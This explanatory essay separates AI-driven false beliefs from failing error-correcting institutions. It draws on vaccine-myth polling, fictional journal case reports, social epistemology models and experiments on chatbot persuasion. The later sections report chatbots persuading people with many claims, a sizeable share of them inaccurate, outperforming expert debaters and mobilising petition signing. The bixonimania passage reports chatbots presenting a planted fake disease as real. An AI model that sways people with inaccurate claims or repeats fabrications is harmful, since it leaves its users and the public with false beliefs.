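# False beliefs and failing epistemic institutions as two kinds of harm from AI

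## False beliefs and failing institutions as two kinds of damage

Artificial intelligence can damage a society's knowledge by leading more people to believe false things or by weakening the institutions that find and correct false claims. Loose terms such as "misinformation" and "epistemic harm" (harm to knowledge) are used for both, even though either can occur without the other. People can hold many false beliefs while their scientists and courts work well, and most of their beliefs can remain true for years after those scientists and courts have stopped checking much.

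A population's *belief contents* are the individual claims its members hold to be true or false. An *epistemic institution* is an organised process that produces, tests and corrects claims for a society, such as a newsroom, a court, or peer review, in which specialists check a paper before a journal prints it. *Error correction* means finding a false claim, publicly marking it as false, replacing it, and getting the correction to the people who rely on the claim. Retracting a medical paper does not meet this definition if no doctor sees the retraction notice.

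### A rumour and a journal

The rumour that vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) cause autism is a clear case of damage to belief contents. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 66% had heard that there was proof of such a link, almost the same share as in 2023. Far fewer were convinced. For each of several common vaccine myths, including this one, under a tenth of adults answered "definitely true", while at least half gave an unsure answer, either "probably true" or "probably false". Medical researchers have the right answer, but it has failed to reach or persuade part of the public, and some parents may turn down a vaccine as a result.

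A medical journal, by contrast, is damaged as an institution if it no longer finds its bad papers, or finds them and does not correct or retract them. A recent Canadian case comes fairly close, though AI had no part in it. Since 2000, *Paediatrics & Child Health*, the journal of the Canadian Paediatric Society, had run short articles that each described a patient. Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published for 25 years …* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, after an article in the New Yorker, the journal corrected 138 of them to say that the patients were fictional. The Canadian Paediatric Society explains that these were teaching tools and not "case reports" in the usual sense. In AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Joan Robinson, adds that nearly all of them described well-known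 conditions, for which nobody would ever cite a single case.

More than 2,000 academic papers cited the articles or drew on them, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies*, and one invented case lent support to a disputed theory that babies can overdose on codeine through breast milk. Some of those papers probably cited an article for something other than its made-up patient, so the number that relied on a fictional case is likely smaller. An opinion poll would not have detected the problem, because hardly anyone outside paediatrics had a view on these cases. The process for correcting errors failed. The *correction delay*, the time between a false claim's appearance and its correction among those who act on it, was 25 years for the oldest articles, and a magazine prompted the correction.

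### Four steps of correction

Correcting an error takes four steps. Somebody has to detect that a claim may be wrong, and somebody competent has to weigh the evidence and adjudicate. The ruling has to be published where users of the claim will see it, and those users have to believe it. Correction fails if any step fails, so one weak step can prevent most corrections. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of errors are corrected. If the success rate of just one step drops to 10%, the figure falls to about 7%.

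AI strains error detection mainly through volume. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that generative systems produce plausible material orders of magnitude faster than people can reliably verify it. Invented references are a familiar example, and Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a steep rise in tips about them as chatbots spread. In one pharmacy-journal paper, five of the 17 references do not appear to exist, including an article falsely credited to Retraction Watch's cofounder. The rise in tips is ambiguous evidence of strain, though, because each tip also means that a reader caught an error.

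Adjudication depends on people who know the subject and take the time to decide. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI systems erode expertise and short-circuit decision-making by design, rather than through misuse. This would happen on a small scale if a journal referee pasted a manuscript into a chatbot and signed the output. The journal would have a review, but no specialist would have judged the paper. Hartzog and Silbey even call current AI a death sentence for civic institutions. That is a forecast based on how the systems work, and it needs checking against what has happened in particular institutions.

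At the publishing step, claims spread without their corrections. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which deals with populations of AI agents that build on one another's output, proposes a scientific record that separates the fact that a claim was published from the claim's current standing. The record would also link each correction to the later work that depends on the claim. Ordinary journals do this inconsistently. An *answer engine*, a search or chat product that replies with AI-written text instead of a list of links, adds to the problem because its readers may never see the page that carries the correction notice.

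The correction to the MMR rumour failed because many people did not believe it. KFF (2026) reports that 39% of American adults who have no doctor or other provider they trust with health questions believe or lean towards believing a false claim about the MMR vaccine. People without such a provider are more likely than others to accept several such myths, and so are people who turn to social media or AI chatbots for health information at least weekly. This last finding is a correlation, and the causation could easily run the other way, with people who already distrust doctors going to chatbots instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes "epistemic learned helplessness", in which checking becomes so hard that people give up on finding out what is true. They are then no more likely to accept a sound correction than the error.

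In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. They published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some of the clues they planted that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper states that all of it is made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and rather rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

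So far the damage consists of false beliefs, and it is fairly mild. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that a chatbot given only the symptoms first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after working through the alternatives. But then a peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited the fake research and described the condition as an emerging one. According to Osmanovic Thunström, that citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that the journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* contacted it. ChatGPT told *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, and a few days later that it was real.

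The experiment cannot show how often this happens. A disease with no real literature behind it is about the easiest target, since nothing on the web contradicts the fake. But the experiment does show how one kind of damage can worsen the other. A false claim gets into a chatbot, careless authors and referees let it into a journal, and the journal's reputation then makes the claim harder to correct.

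### Two societies

One society can have more error than another and still get rid of it faster. Suppose that 30% of people in society A believe some falsehood and that the share halves every year. In society B only 10% believe it, but the share halves every 20 years. After *t* years the shares are 30 × 2^(−*t*) per cent in A and 10 × 2^(−*t*/20) per cent in B.

| Years elapsed | Society A | Society B |
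|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 7.1% |

On the first day, the share of people who believe the falsehood is three times as high in A as in B. The shares are equal after about 20 months, and at five years B's is about nine times A's. A poll on the first day would therefore have wrongly ranked A as worse off. B is also worse off when measured by the total time people spend in error. Over the whole decline, the average member of A believes the falsehood for about five months and the average member of B for nearly three years.

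New falsehoods also keep appearing. If one of the same initial size appears every year, A settles at about 0.6 false beliefs per person, while B, which corrects errors more slowly, climbs towards 2.9 over several decades.

In the example, A is worse off for the first 20 months, and if an election or an epidemic falls in that period, its fast recovery comes too late to help. The halving times are also assumptions. In a real society they would depend on more than institutions, because people also drop beliefs out of boredom or when a newer rumour replaces the old one. So the calculation doesn't show which kind of damage matters more, but it does show that a single poll can't settle the question.

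### Information integrity and epistemic security

Policy writers use two terms that roughly match this division. In *Epistemic security*, part of a toolkit from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), *information integrity* concerns the quality of content, while *epistemic security* concerns the stability of the knowledge system itself. On that reading, a flood of fake vaccine stories is a problem of information integrity, while a journal with no working way to find its own errors is a problem of epistemic security.

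The contrast between content and system is useful, but the terms "information integrity" and "epistemic security" do not mark it reliably. A companion page in the same toolkit, GFMD's *Information integrity*, uses that term more broadly to cover the systems and processes through which people create, distribute and receive information, which is most of what epistemic security is supposed to mean. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted an official definition in December 2024. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2025) defines integrity as the result of an information environment that promotes access to accurate, evidence-based and varied sources. Its *Facts not Fakes* recommends policy that "focuses on processes rather than on content", partly to keep governments from becoming arbiters of truth. Yadav, Wanless and Lai conclude that "information integrity"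 still lacks a consistent definition and scope.

The term "epistemic security" in its present policy sense goes back to *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published on 14 October 2020. The report defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. According to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, its researchers had worked with the Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory on invented crisis scenarios to find out what hinders well-informed decisions and timely collective action.

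The researchers called one of their worst-case futures "epistemic babble". In The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), one of them describes it as a future in which information is easy to get but the public has entirely lost the ability to tell truth from fiction, so nobody can organise cooperation in the next pandemic. The article distinguishes "adversaries", who mislead on purpose, from "blunderers", who spread falsehoods by accident or with good intentions. The journal with the fictional patients would count as a blunderer.

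The idea has since entered British policy debate. *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), from the London think tank Demos, recast it as a matter of "information supply chains" that a government can map and reinforce, much as it would for food or fuel. Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) defines epistemic security more loosely, as a society's collective ability "to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". This definition covers the people who use information as well as the processes that supply it.

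### People's own skill at judging claims

People's skill at judging claims is a third target for damage, between beliefs and institutions. This skill is distinct from having true beliefs, since someone who has it can still be wrong about vaccines and someone who lacks it can be right by luck. The OECD calls a version of it media and information literacy, the skills that let citizens find, understand and use information critically. Epistemic security also requires recipients who are sensitive to the information they get, according to *Exploring epistemic security* in International Security Journal.

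AI could weaken people's ability to evaluate claims even when its answers are right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for a condition in which fluent, plausible language takes the place of evaluation. The definition does not depend on error rates, since a person who accepts a hundred correct answers because they read well has not checked any of them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that AI does not show the hesitation or self-doubt that helps people notice when human experts go beyond what they know, so heavy users may find it nearly impossible to recognise when their sources have become unreliable. Its example is a doctor who stops reasoning about a case and fully adopts the AI's verdict. Both papers argue from how the systems work, and neither shows how much skill people are actually losing.

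The loss would also affect both other targets. The half of KFF's respondents who are unsure have little else to rely on when they hear the next rumour, and journals recruit their referees from the same population that is learning to depend on chatbots.

### Two questions and three views

People who worry about these harms disagree on two questions. The first is which kind of damage could grow until it caused a catastrophe or left a society unable to deal with one. For instance, in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR [global catastrophic risk] Cause Area?*, Seger (2023) bases her case on the rising level of epistemic security that societies need. The second is how anyone would notice the damage in time. Pollsters can ask people what they believe, but a journal or a court can keep publishing papers or judgments for years while its checking gets worse.

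There are three main views of the chief danger. On the mass-persuasion view, it is that AI changes what very many people believe, because people vote, spend and take medicines according to their beliefs. On the correction view, which Hartzog and Silbey's argument supports, it is the loss of the institutions that find mistakes, since a society that keeps them can recover from almost any error. On the crisis view, one well-timed fabrication could do the harm before beliefs slowly shift or institutions slowly fail. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, describes how false rumours on WhatsApp in 2019 led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, a British bank that was still solvent.

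## Why accurate individuals do not guarantee an accurate group

Philosophers distinguished the accuracy of individuals from the accuracy of groups well before chatbots existed. Their field, social epistemology, studies how people find out what is true with the help of others or despite them. In several of its results, a group reaches worse conclusions even though each member has become more accurate or better informed.

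### Goldman's test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes the influence of Alvin Goldman's 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* on the field as hard to overstate. *Social Epistemology* (Goldman 1999), a short paper drawn from the book, proposes a test for any social practice, from rules about free speech to ways of choosing experts. A practice is intellectually good if, on average, it leads the people who use it to believe more truths. The test treats belief as a matter of degree, so a rise in a reader's confidence from 0.4 to 0.8 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. Agreement alone does not count as a gain, since people can agree on something false, such as that the earth is flat.

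By this test, a journal or a court is only as good as the beliefs it produces. But the test concerns what a practice does on average, and a population's beliefs on one day are poor evidence of that, so it favours those who worry mainly about false beliefs less than it may seem to. The test is also hard to apply. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2012) recounts Goldman's own worry that we often don't know which beliefs are true.

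The test leaves open whether a group can know something its members don't, or fail to know something they do. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, discusses a remark by Sandy Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, that before the attacks of 11 September 2001 "the F.B.I. didn't know what it did know". Goldman takes this to mean that field agents in places such as Minneapolis and Phoenix each knew that one or another future hijacker was taking flying lessons, but the officials in Washington who could have acted did not know the pattern. This could happen without any agent believing anything false. The bureau failed to pass reports upwards and pool them, though Goldman concedes that the public record does not show exactly where the process broke down.

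Groups can also reach inconsistent conclusions when everyone's opinion is known. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each requirement, yet a majority also rejects liability, so the court's conclusions are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid this if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike and handles every proposition in the same way.

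Goldman argues that groups should aim at truth, and that treating all members alike often gets in the way. His example is a weather bureau with two forecasters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the better forecasters. The best weighting reaches 92.7% by following the two better forecasters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. So the same five people can form a more or less accurate bureau, depending on how it combines their forecasts.

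### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) used theorems to argue that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If both claims are true, we cannot work out how to organise a good scientific community from advice on how to be a good scientist.

The model links scientists in a fixed network. In each round, every scientist chooses an action, such as testing one of several rival theories, and gets a result that depends partly on luck. Scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours. A "method" is a rule that turns everything a scientist has seen into probabilities for the next choice. A method succeeds if the chance of choosing a best action approaches 100% as the number of rounds grows without limit. The four criteria of rationality apply this standard under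 different assumptions about who else is in the network.

| Criterion | Applies to | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | One method | None |
| Convergent in an isolated group | A set of methods | Only users of those methods |
| Universally convergent | One method | Anyone at all |
| Group universally convergent | A set of methods | Anyone, if the set's users stay linked to one another |

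An example shows the first half of the thesis. A scientist usually picks the option that has done best so far, but in round *n* she experiments at random with probability 1/*n*. Working alone, she succeeds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps trying every option, though less and less often. In a group, she experiments less because colleagues also supply her with data. The probability becomes 1/*n*^*k*, where *k* is the number of people whose results she sees, including herself. In a pair it is 1/*n*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, so both scientists eventually stop experimenting. There is some chance that they settle permanently on an inferior option. The proof requires a "difficult" problem, in which no action is sure to succeed or fail and no finite run of results reveals the best one.

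The second half relies on stubborn scientists. Each has a favourite theory, tries it now and then even when another looks better, and otherwise uses whichever has worked best. Alone, such a scientist can stay with a bad favourite forever. But if every theory has at least one such advocate, the whole group finds a best theory, because its advocate keeps producing evidence that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Goldman gives a similar example about honey bees. A bee looking for work follows one returning forager's dance and flies off without comparing it with the others. If every bee compared all the dances and chose the best patch of flowers, the colony would crowd into one patch, which might be small or short-lived.

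However, the thesis fails under the stricter standard. If every member's method would succeed in any group, their accuracy is robust enough to guarantee that the group is accurate too. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues claim only "qualified support" for the thesis. Their standard also concerns what happens eventually, so meeting it does not guarantee an accurate answer by a particular date. The fixed network and unchanging odds are simplifications too. They reply that any richer model could contain the same methods and would show the same split between individual and group success. That seems right, but it shows only that the split is possible, not that it is common.

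### Settling too early

An earlier model shows how a group of sensible people can settle on the wrong answer. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) adapted it from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Their estimates of the probability that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment he or she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

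Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but both researchers get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that occurs 40% of the time if it is better and 60% of the time if it is worse. All four share their results and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Since all are now below one half, everybody uses the old treatment, which yields no information about the new one, and the group never discovers its mistake. The probability that both researchers get discouraging results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard of her colleague's result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

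Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. In a "cycle" each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a "complete" network each sees everyone's results. Researchers in the cycle found the better treatment more often, but those in the complete network found it faster. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

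Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model over a wider range of parameter values and found that these results depend heavily on which values are used. Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, raising the better rate to 51% cuts the cycle's advantage to under two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage is gone. The advantage is also small in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The cycle always reached it but took 1,977 rounds. Limited communication helps noticeably only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are nearly equal.

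Even then, there are better remedies than cutting links. Researchers can require more data before they settle, or keep exploring an option that looks unpromising. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some participants push a view regardless of the evidence, and better-connected networks do better. In a 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called cutting links "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they conclude more mildly that we should be less confident that the effect is common in real communities. Zollman's claim that the ranking of networks holds for any setting was too strong, but his example still shows that a group can discard the truth without anyone reasoning badly.

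In all these networks the researchers pass on data, so more links mean more data for everyone. People who ask the same chatbot a question and adopt its answer share a conclusion but add no evidence of their own, so the reason well-connected groups usually do well does not apply to them.

### A jury of 101

Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake tells us nothing about whether another is mistaken. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

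P = Σ (from *k* = 51 to 101) C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*) ≈ 0.84

Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 101. If everyone instead copies a single source that is right 60% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but there is in effect only one vote, so the majority is right 60% of the time. Increasing the group to 1,001 people would leave that figure at 60%, whereas a majority of 1,001 independent voters would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

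Much of the damage occurs when only a minority copies. In the table, those who do not copy still vote independently and are right 55% of the time.

| People who copy the source | Average individual accuracy | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 84% |
| 11 | 55.5% | 76% |
| 21 | 56% | 63% |
| 31 | 56.5% | 60% |
| 101 | 60% | 60% |

The copiers vote as a block, and the others are so evenly divided that a block of 31 nearly always decides the result. If the group knew who had copied, it could apply Goldman's lesson about weighting and count the block as one vote. With 21 copiers, that would bring the majority's accuracy back up to about 82%. Usually nobody knows who copied, and even two different sources may not be independent. In the bixonimania experiment, Copilot and Gemini both repeated claims about the same invented disease.

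The assumptions favour the independent group. Real people read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices, so their errors were never fully independent. Independence also helps only if people do better than chance. If each of the 101 were right 45% of the time, the majority would be right only 16% of the time, and copying the source would be much better. A good chatbot is also probably right far more often than the assumed 60% on everyday factual questions, and any source that is right more than 84% of the time beats the independent majority.

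If the source is right 95% of the time, the group believes more truths than before, so the change is a gain by Goldman's test. But in the other 5% of cases, all 101 people are wrong. When people judge independently and the majority is wrong, on average about 48 of the 101 still have the right answer, and they can object, ask for another vote or look for more evidence. So a shared source can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to find.

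Diversity can make a group more accurate even when its members don't copy one another. *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust, 2022) gives the example of a jury for which 65% of questions are ordinary and 35% are of a special kind. Regular jurors are right on 99% of ordinary questions and 50% of special ones, or about 82% overall. "Erratic" jurors are right on only 10% of ordinary questions but 90% of special ones, or 38% overall. Five regular jurors reach the right verdict about 82.5% of the time, while three regular jurors and two erratic ones reach it about 91% of the time. Teaching the two erratic jurors to think like the others would more than double their individual accuracy but make the jury less accurate.

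The effect occurs only with certain numbers. Daoust's opening example is a table of three jurors and five cases, in which the jury's record falls from 80% to 60% when its weakest member improves from 40% to 60%. Daoust warns that such tables can mislead, and this one does, because the same change would raise the jury's expected accuracy from about 57% to 64% with the probabilities he later assigns to those jurors.

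### People who ignore the crowd

The second half of the independence thesis suggests an odd explanation of why real groups succeed, which is that their members are irrational in useful ways. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt such explanations, arguing that it would be quite a coincidence if people's mistakes regularly benefited the group.

In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and ignore their own information. In the standard experiment, the experimenter randomly picks one of two urns, one with two-thirds black balls and the other with two-thirds white. Players take turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back, and announcing which urn they think it is. If the first two players say "white", the third should say "white" even if she drew a black ball, because their guesses suggest two white draws, which outweigh her one black. Everyone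 after her is in the same position, so their guesses don't reveal what they drew, and the whole group may follow two misleading draws.

Many people rely on their own evidence instead of copying others. In one laboratory study, when the ball a player had drawn conflicted with the total evidence, 26% of guesses followed the ball. In another, professional traders declined to join a cascade 51% of the time and students 39%. The traders avoided more of the false cascades and earned about as much as the students. On the usual account, people who rely on their own evidence in these cases are irrational but benefit the group.

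Rich and Liu instead treat the traders as cooperating. In their simulation of ten players, when the third player reports her own ball, her accuracy falls from 74% to 67%, but each of the last six players gains two or three percentage points. Average accuracy rises slightly, from 75.2% to 75.9%. If the same people play repeatedly and take turns at going third, everyone can benefit, so reporting one's own evidence can be rational in the way that returning a favour is. People may also want a reputation for independent thinking. Rich and Liu offer these explanations as hypotheses and don't show which one explains the traders' behaviour.

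Their doubts are only about whether the second half of the thesis describes real groups, not about the theorems. They find nothing suspicious in the first half, which is the one that matters for a shared chatbot. Someone who replaces her own judgement, which is right 55% of the time, with a chatbot's answer that is right 60% of the time does much the same thing as the third player who follows the crowd, because she is right more often but the group loses her evidence.

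### Many people, one language model

A population also needs people who know why its beliefs are true. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes beliefs that are justified because they come from a reliable source from those that are justified because the believer understands the reasons for them, which Hila calls reflective justification. *Collective justification* is the way a community divides the work of justifying beliefs among its members, so that a patient can rely on a doctor who understands the evidence. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information whose reasons somebody else worked out earlier. The more reliable the models are, the less incentive people have to understand the answers they get. If enough people stop trying to understand them, the community will have fewer members who can produce or defend the knowledge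 it relies on.

Goldman and Hila would disagree about whether people who consult an accurate chatbot gain knowledge. Goldman counts any true belief that comes from a reliable method as knowledge, so on his view these people know a great deal, while Hila holds that only reflective justification produces knowledge. Whether or not they have knowledge, they are badly placed to notice when the chatbot goes wrong.

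One objection is that people have always relied on doctors, encyclopaedias and each other, and no one could check everything. Hila accepts this, and asks only that people who don't know the reasons for a claim keep evaluating how reliable its source is. That is also hard, as Goldman's expert-novice puzzle shows: how can someone with no expertise tell which of two disagreeing experts to believe? When everyone relies on a single source, there isn't even the disagreement that might have prompted the question. Hila's argument does not depend on exactly how much understanding people give up, which is an empirical question.

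### Measuring both

The theory supports measuring beliefs and systems separately. A survey of the 101 voters would show that individual accuracy had risen from 55% to 60%, but not that the majority's accuracy had fallen from 84% to 60%. Detecting that fall would require asking how people reached their answers and how many had used the same source. Measuring only the group's accuracy would miss individual errors. The community of stubborn scientists finds the best theory in the end, but in the meantime many of its members may be working on the wrong one. If the theory concerns a medical treatment, such errors harm patients.

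None of these results shows whether false beliefs or failing institutions matter more. The jury calculation gives every question equal weight, and the theorems do not account for the harm of being wrong for a long time before being right. Ranking the two would require evidence on how much harm false beliefs do while they last and how often real institutions still correct them.

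## The view that mass persuasion and false belief are the main danger

People who hold this view start from the harm false beliefs do while they last. A voter who wrongly thinks a candidate took bribes acts on that belief on election day, and a correction a month later comes too late to change the vote. A parent who believes the rumour that the MMR vaccine causes autism may leave a child unvaccinated in the year of an outbreak. Someone convinced that the other side stole an election may decide that violence is justified. Sound courts and journals do not prevent these harms if people still believe the falsehoods.

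AI could make such beliefs much easier to produce. Campaigners have long wanted to fit an argument to each listener, but somebody had to profile the listeners and write the messages, and the listeners could not reply. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, expect that language models may soon remove these limits. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe a possible "manipulation machine" that finds each person's weak points and writes adverts for them with no human involved. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that persuasion normally spreads from person to person, but a system that talks to millions of people at once could change mass opinion quickly.

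The last argument for this view is that institutions cannot help people who already reject them. A court can publish a sound judgment, and a journal can publish a careful retraction, but neither will persuade someone who has decided that judges and scientists are corrupt. If so, the people most likely to act on a false belief would benefit least from better institutions.

### What one conversation does

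*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, which took place in Britain and collected 76,977 responses across 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no such conversation. The difference between the groups averaged 9.4 points. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

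Instructions and training made a large difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, which is 27% more. Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to produce language, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more draft replies would move the listener most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, the same as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Restricting access to the biggest models would therefore not prevent people from misusing persuasive AI.

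Tailoring made little difference, although the argument emphasises it. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Some other studies have found gains of around 3 points, so the question remains open, but the case for worrying is stronger if it rests on how easily AI can produce arguments, tailored or not.

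The model persuaded people by making many checkable claims, each associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. This reduced its accuracy. In conversations with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, who worked on the trials, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

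Most of the persuasion trials measured opinions about policy, and an opinion about housing or taxes is not true or false in the way that a claim about vaccines is. Moving someone's opinion by 9 points does not by itself give them false beliefs, but the inaccurate claims used to persuade them might. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI built for maximum persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A campaign for a reasonable policy could therefore leave its audience with many false beliefs.

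The effects in real elections varied by country. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Science News, more than 2,300 Americans took part in late summer 2024. Supporters of Kamala Harris who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, before their countries' 2025 elections, the shift was roughly 10 points. About a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. The American shifts seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, as one would expect in a contest where most people had decided long before.

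### Newer models against professionals

Comparing AI with skilled human persuaders shows whether it adds anything to what campaigns can already buy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, using models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

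The debaters then got two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly at most. The AI's replies normally ran to 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was limited to human-length replies at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come more from volume than from rhetorical skill. Listeners were also poor at spotting inaccurate claims, whose share of a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

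The same trials contain the best evidence on how long persuasion lasts. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained (1.9 points, down from 12.9), so AI persuasion can last for months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

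### From opinions to actions

The view also assumes that changing people's minds changes what they do. In April 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reported two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, in which chatbots urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to pig welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, run in March 2026.

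These effects are large for a seven-minute chat, but they only partly support the argument. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people a lot of information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the lack of correlation is weak evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated. Still, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so the chatbots seem to have mobilised sympathisers more than they converted opponents.

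A different danger remains, because a chatbot might help to produce a riot by getting people who already believe a falsehood to act on it, without changing anyone's beliefs. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and nobody has shown effects of this size on voting or vaccination. In the contest with canvassers, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity and the canvassers persuaded them to give an extra 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

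### Outside the paid survey

Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part and was paid. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, lists this among the limits of the 2025 studies and adds that Lin and colleagues did not measure actual voting. Their participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. Outside a study, few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about zoning. In the same Science Media Centre article, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome argues that the results more likely underestimate the effect, because real exposure is continuous and people may trust a chatbot more when it is built into a search engine or a work tool. He may be right about trust,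 but the experiments can't show this because they measured only single conversations or short series of them.

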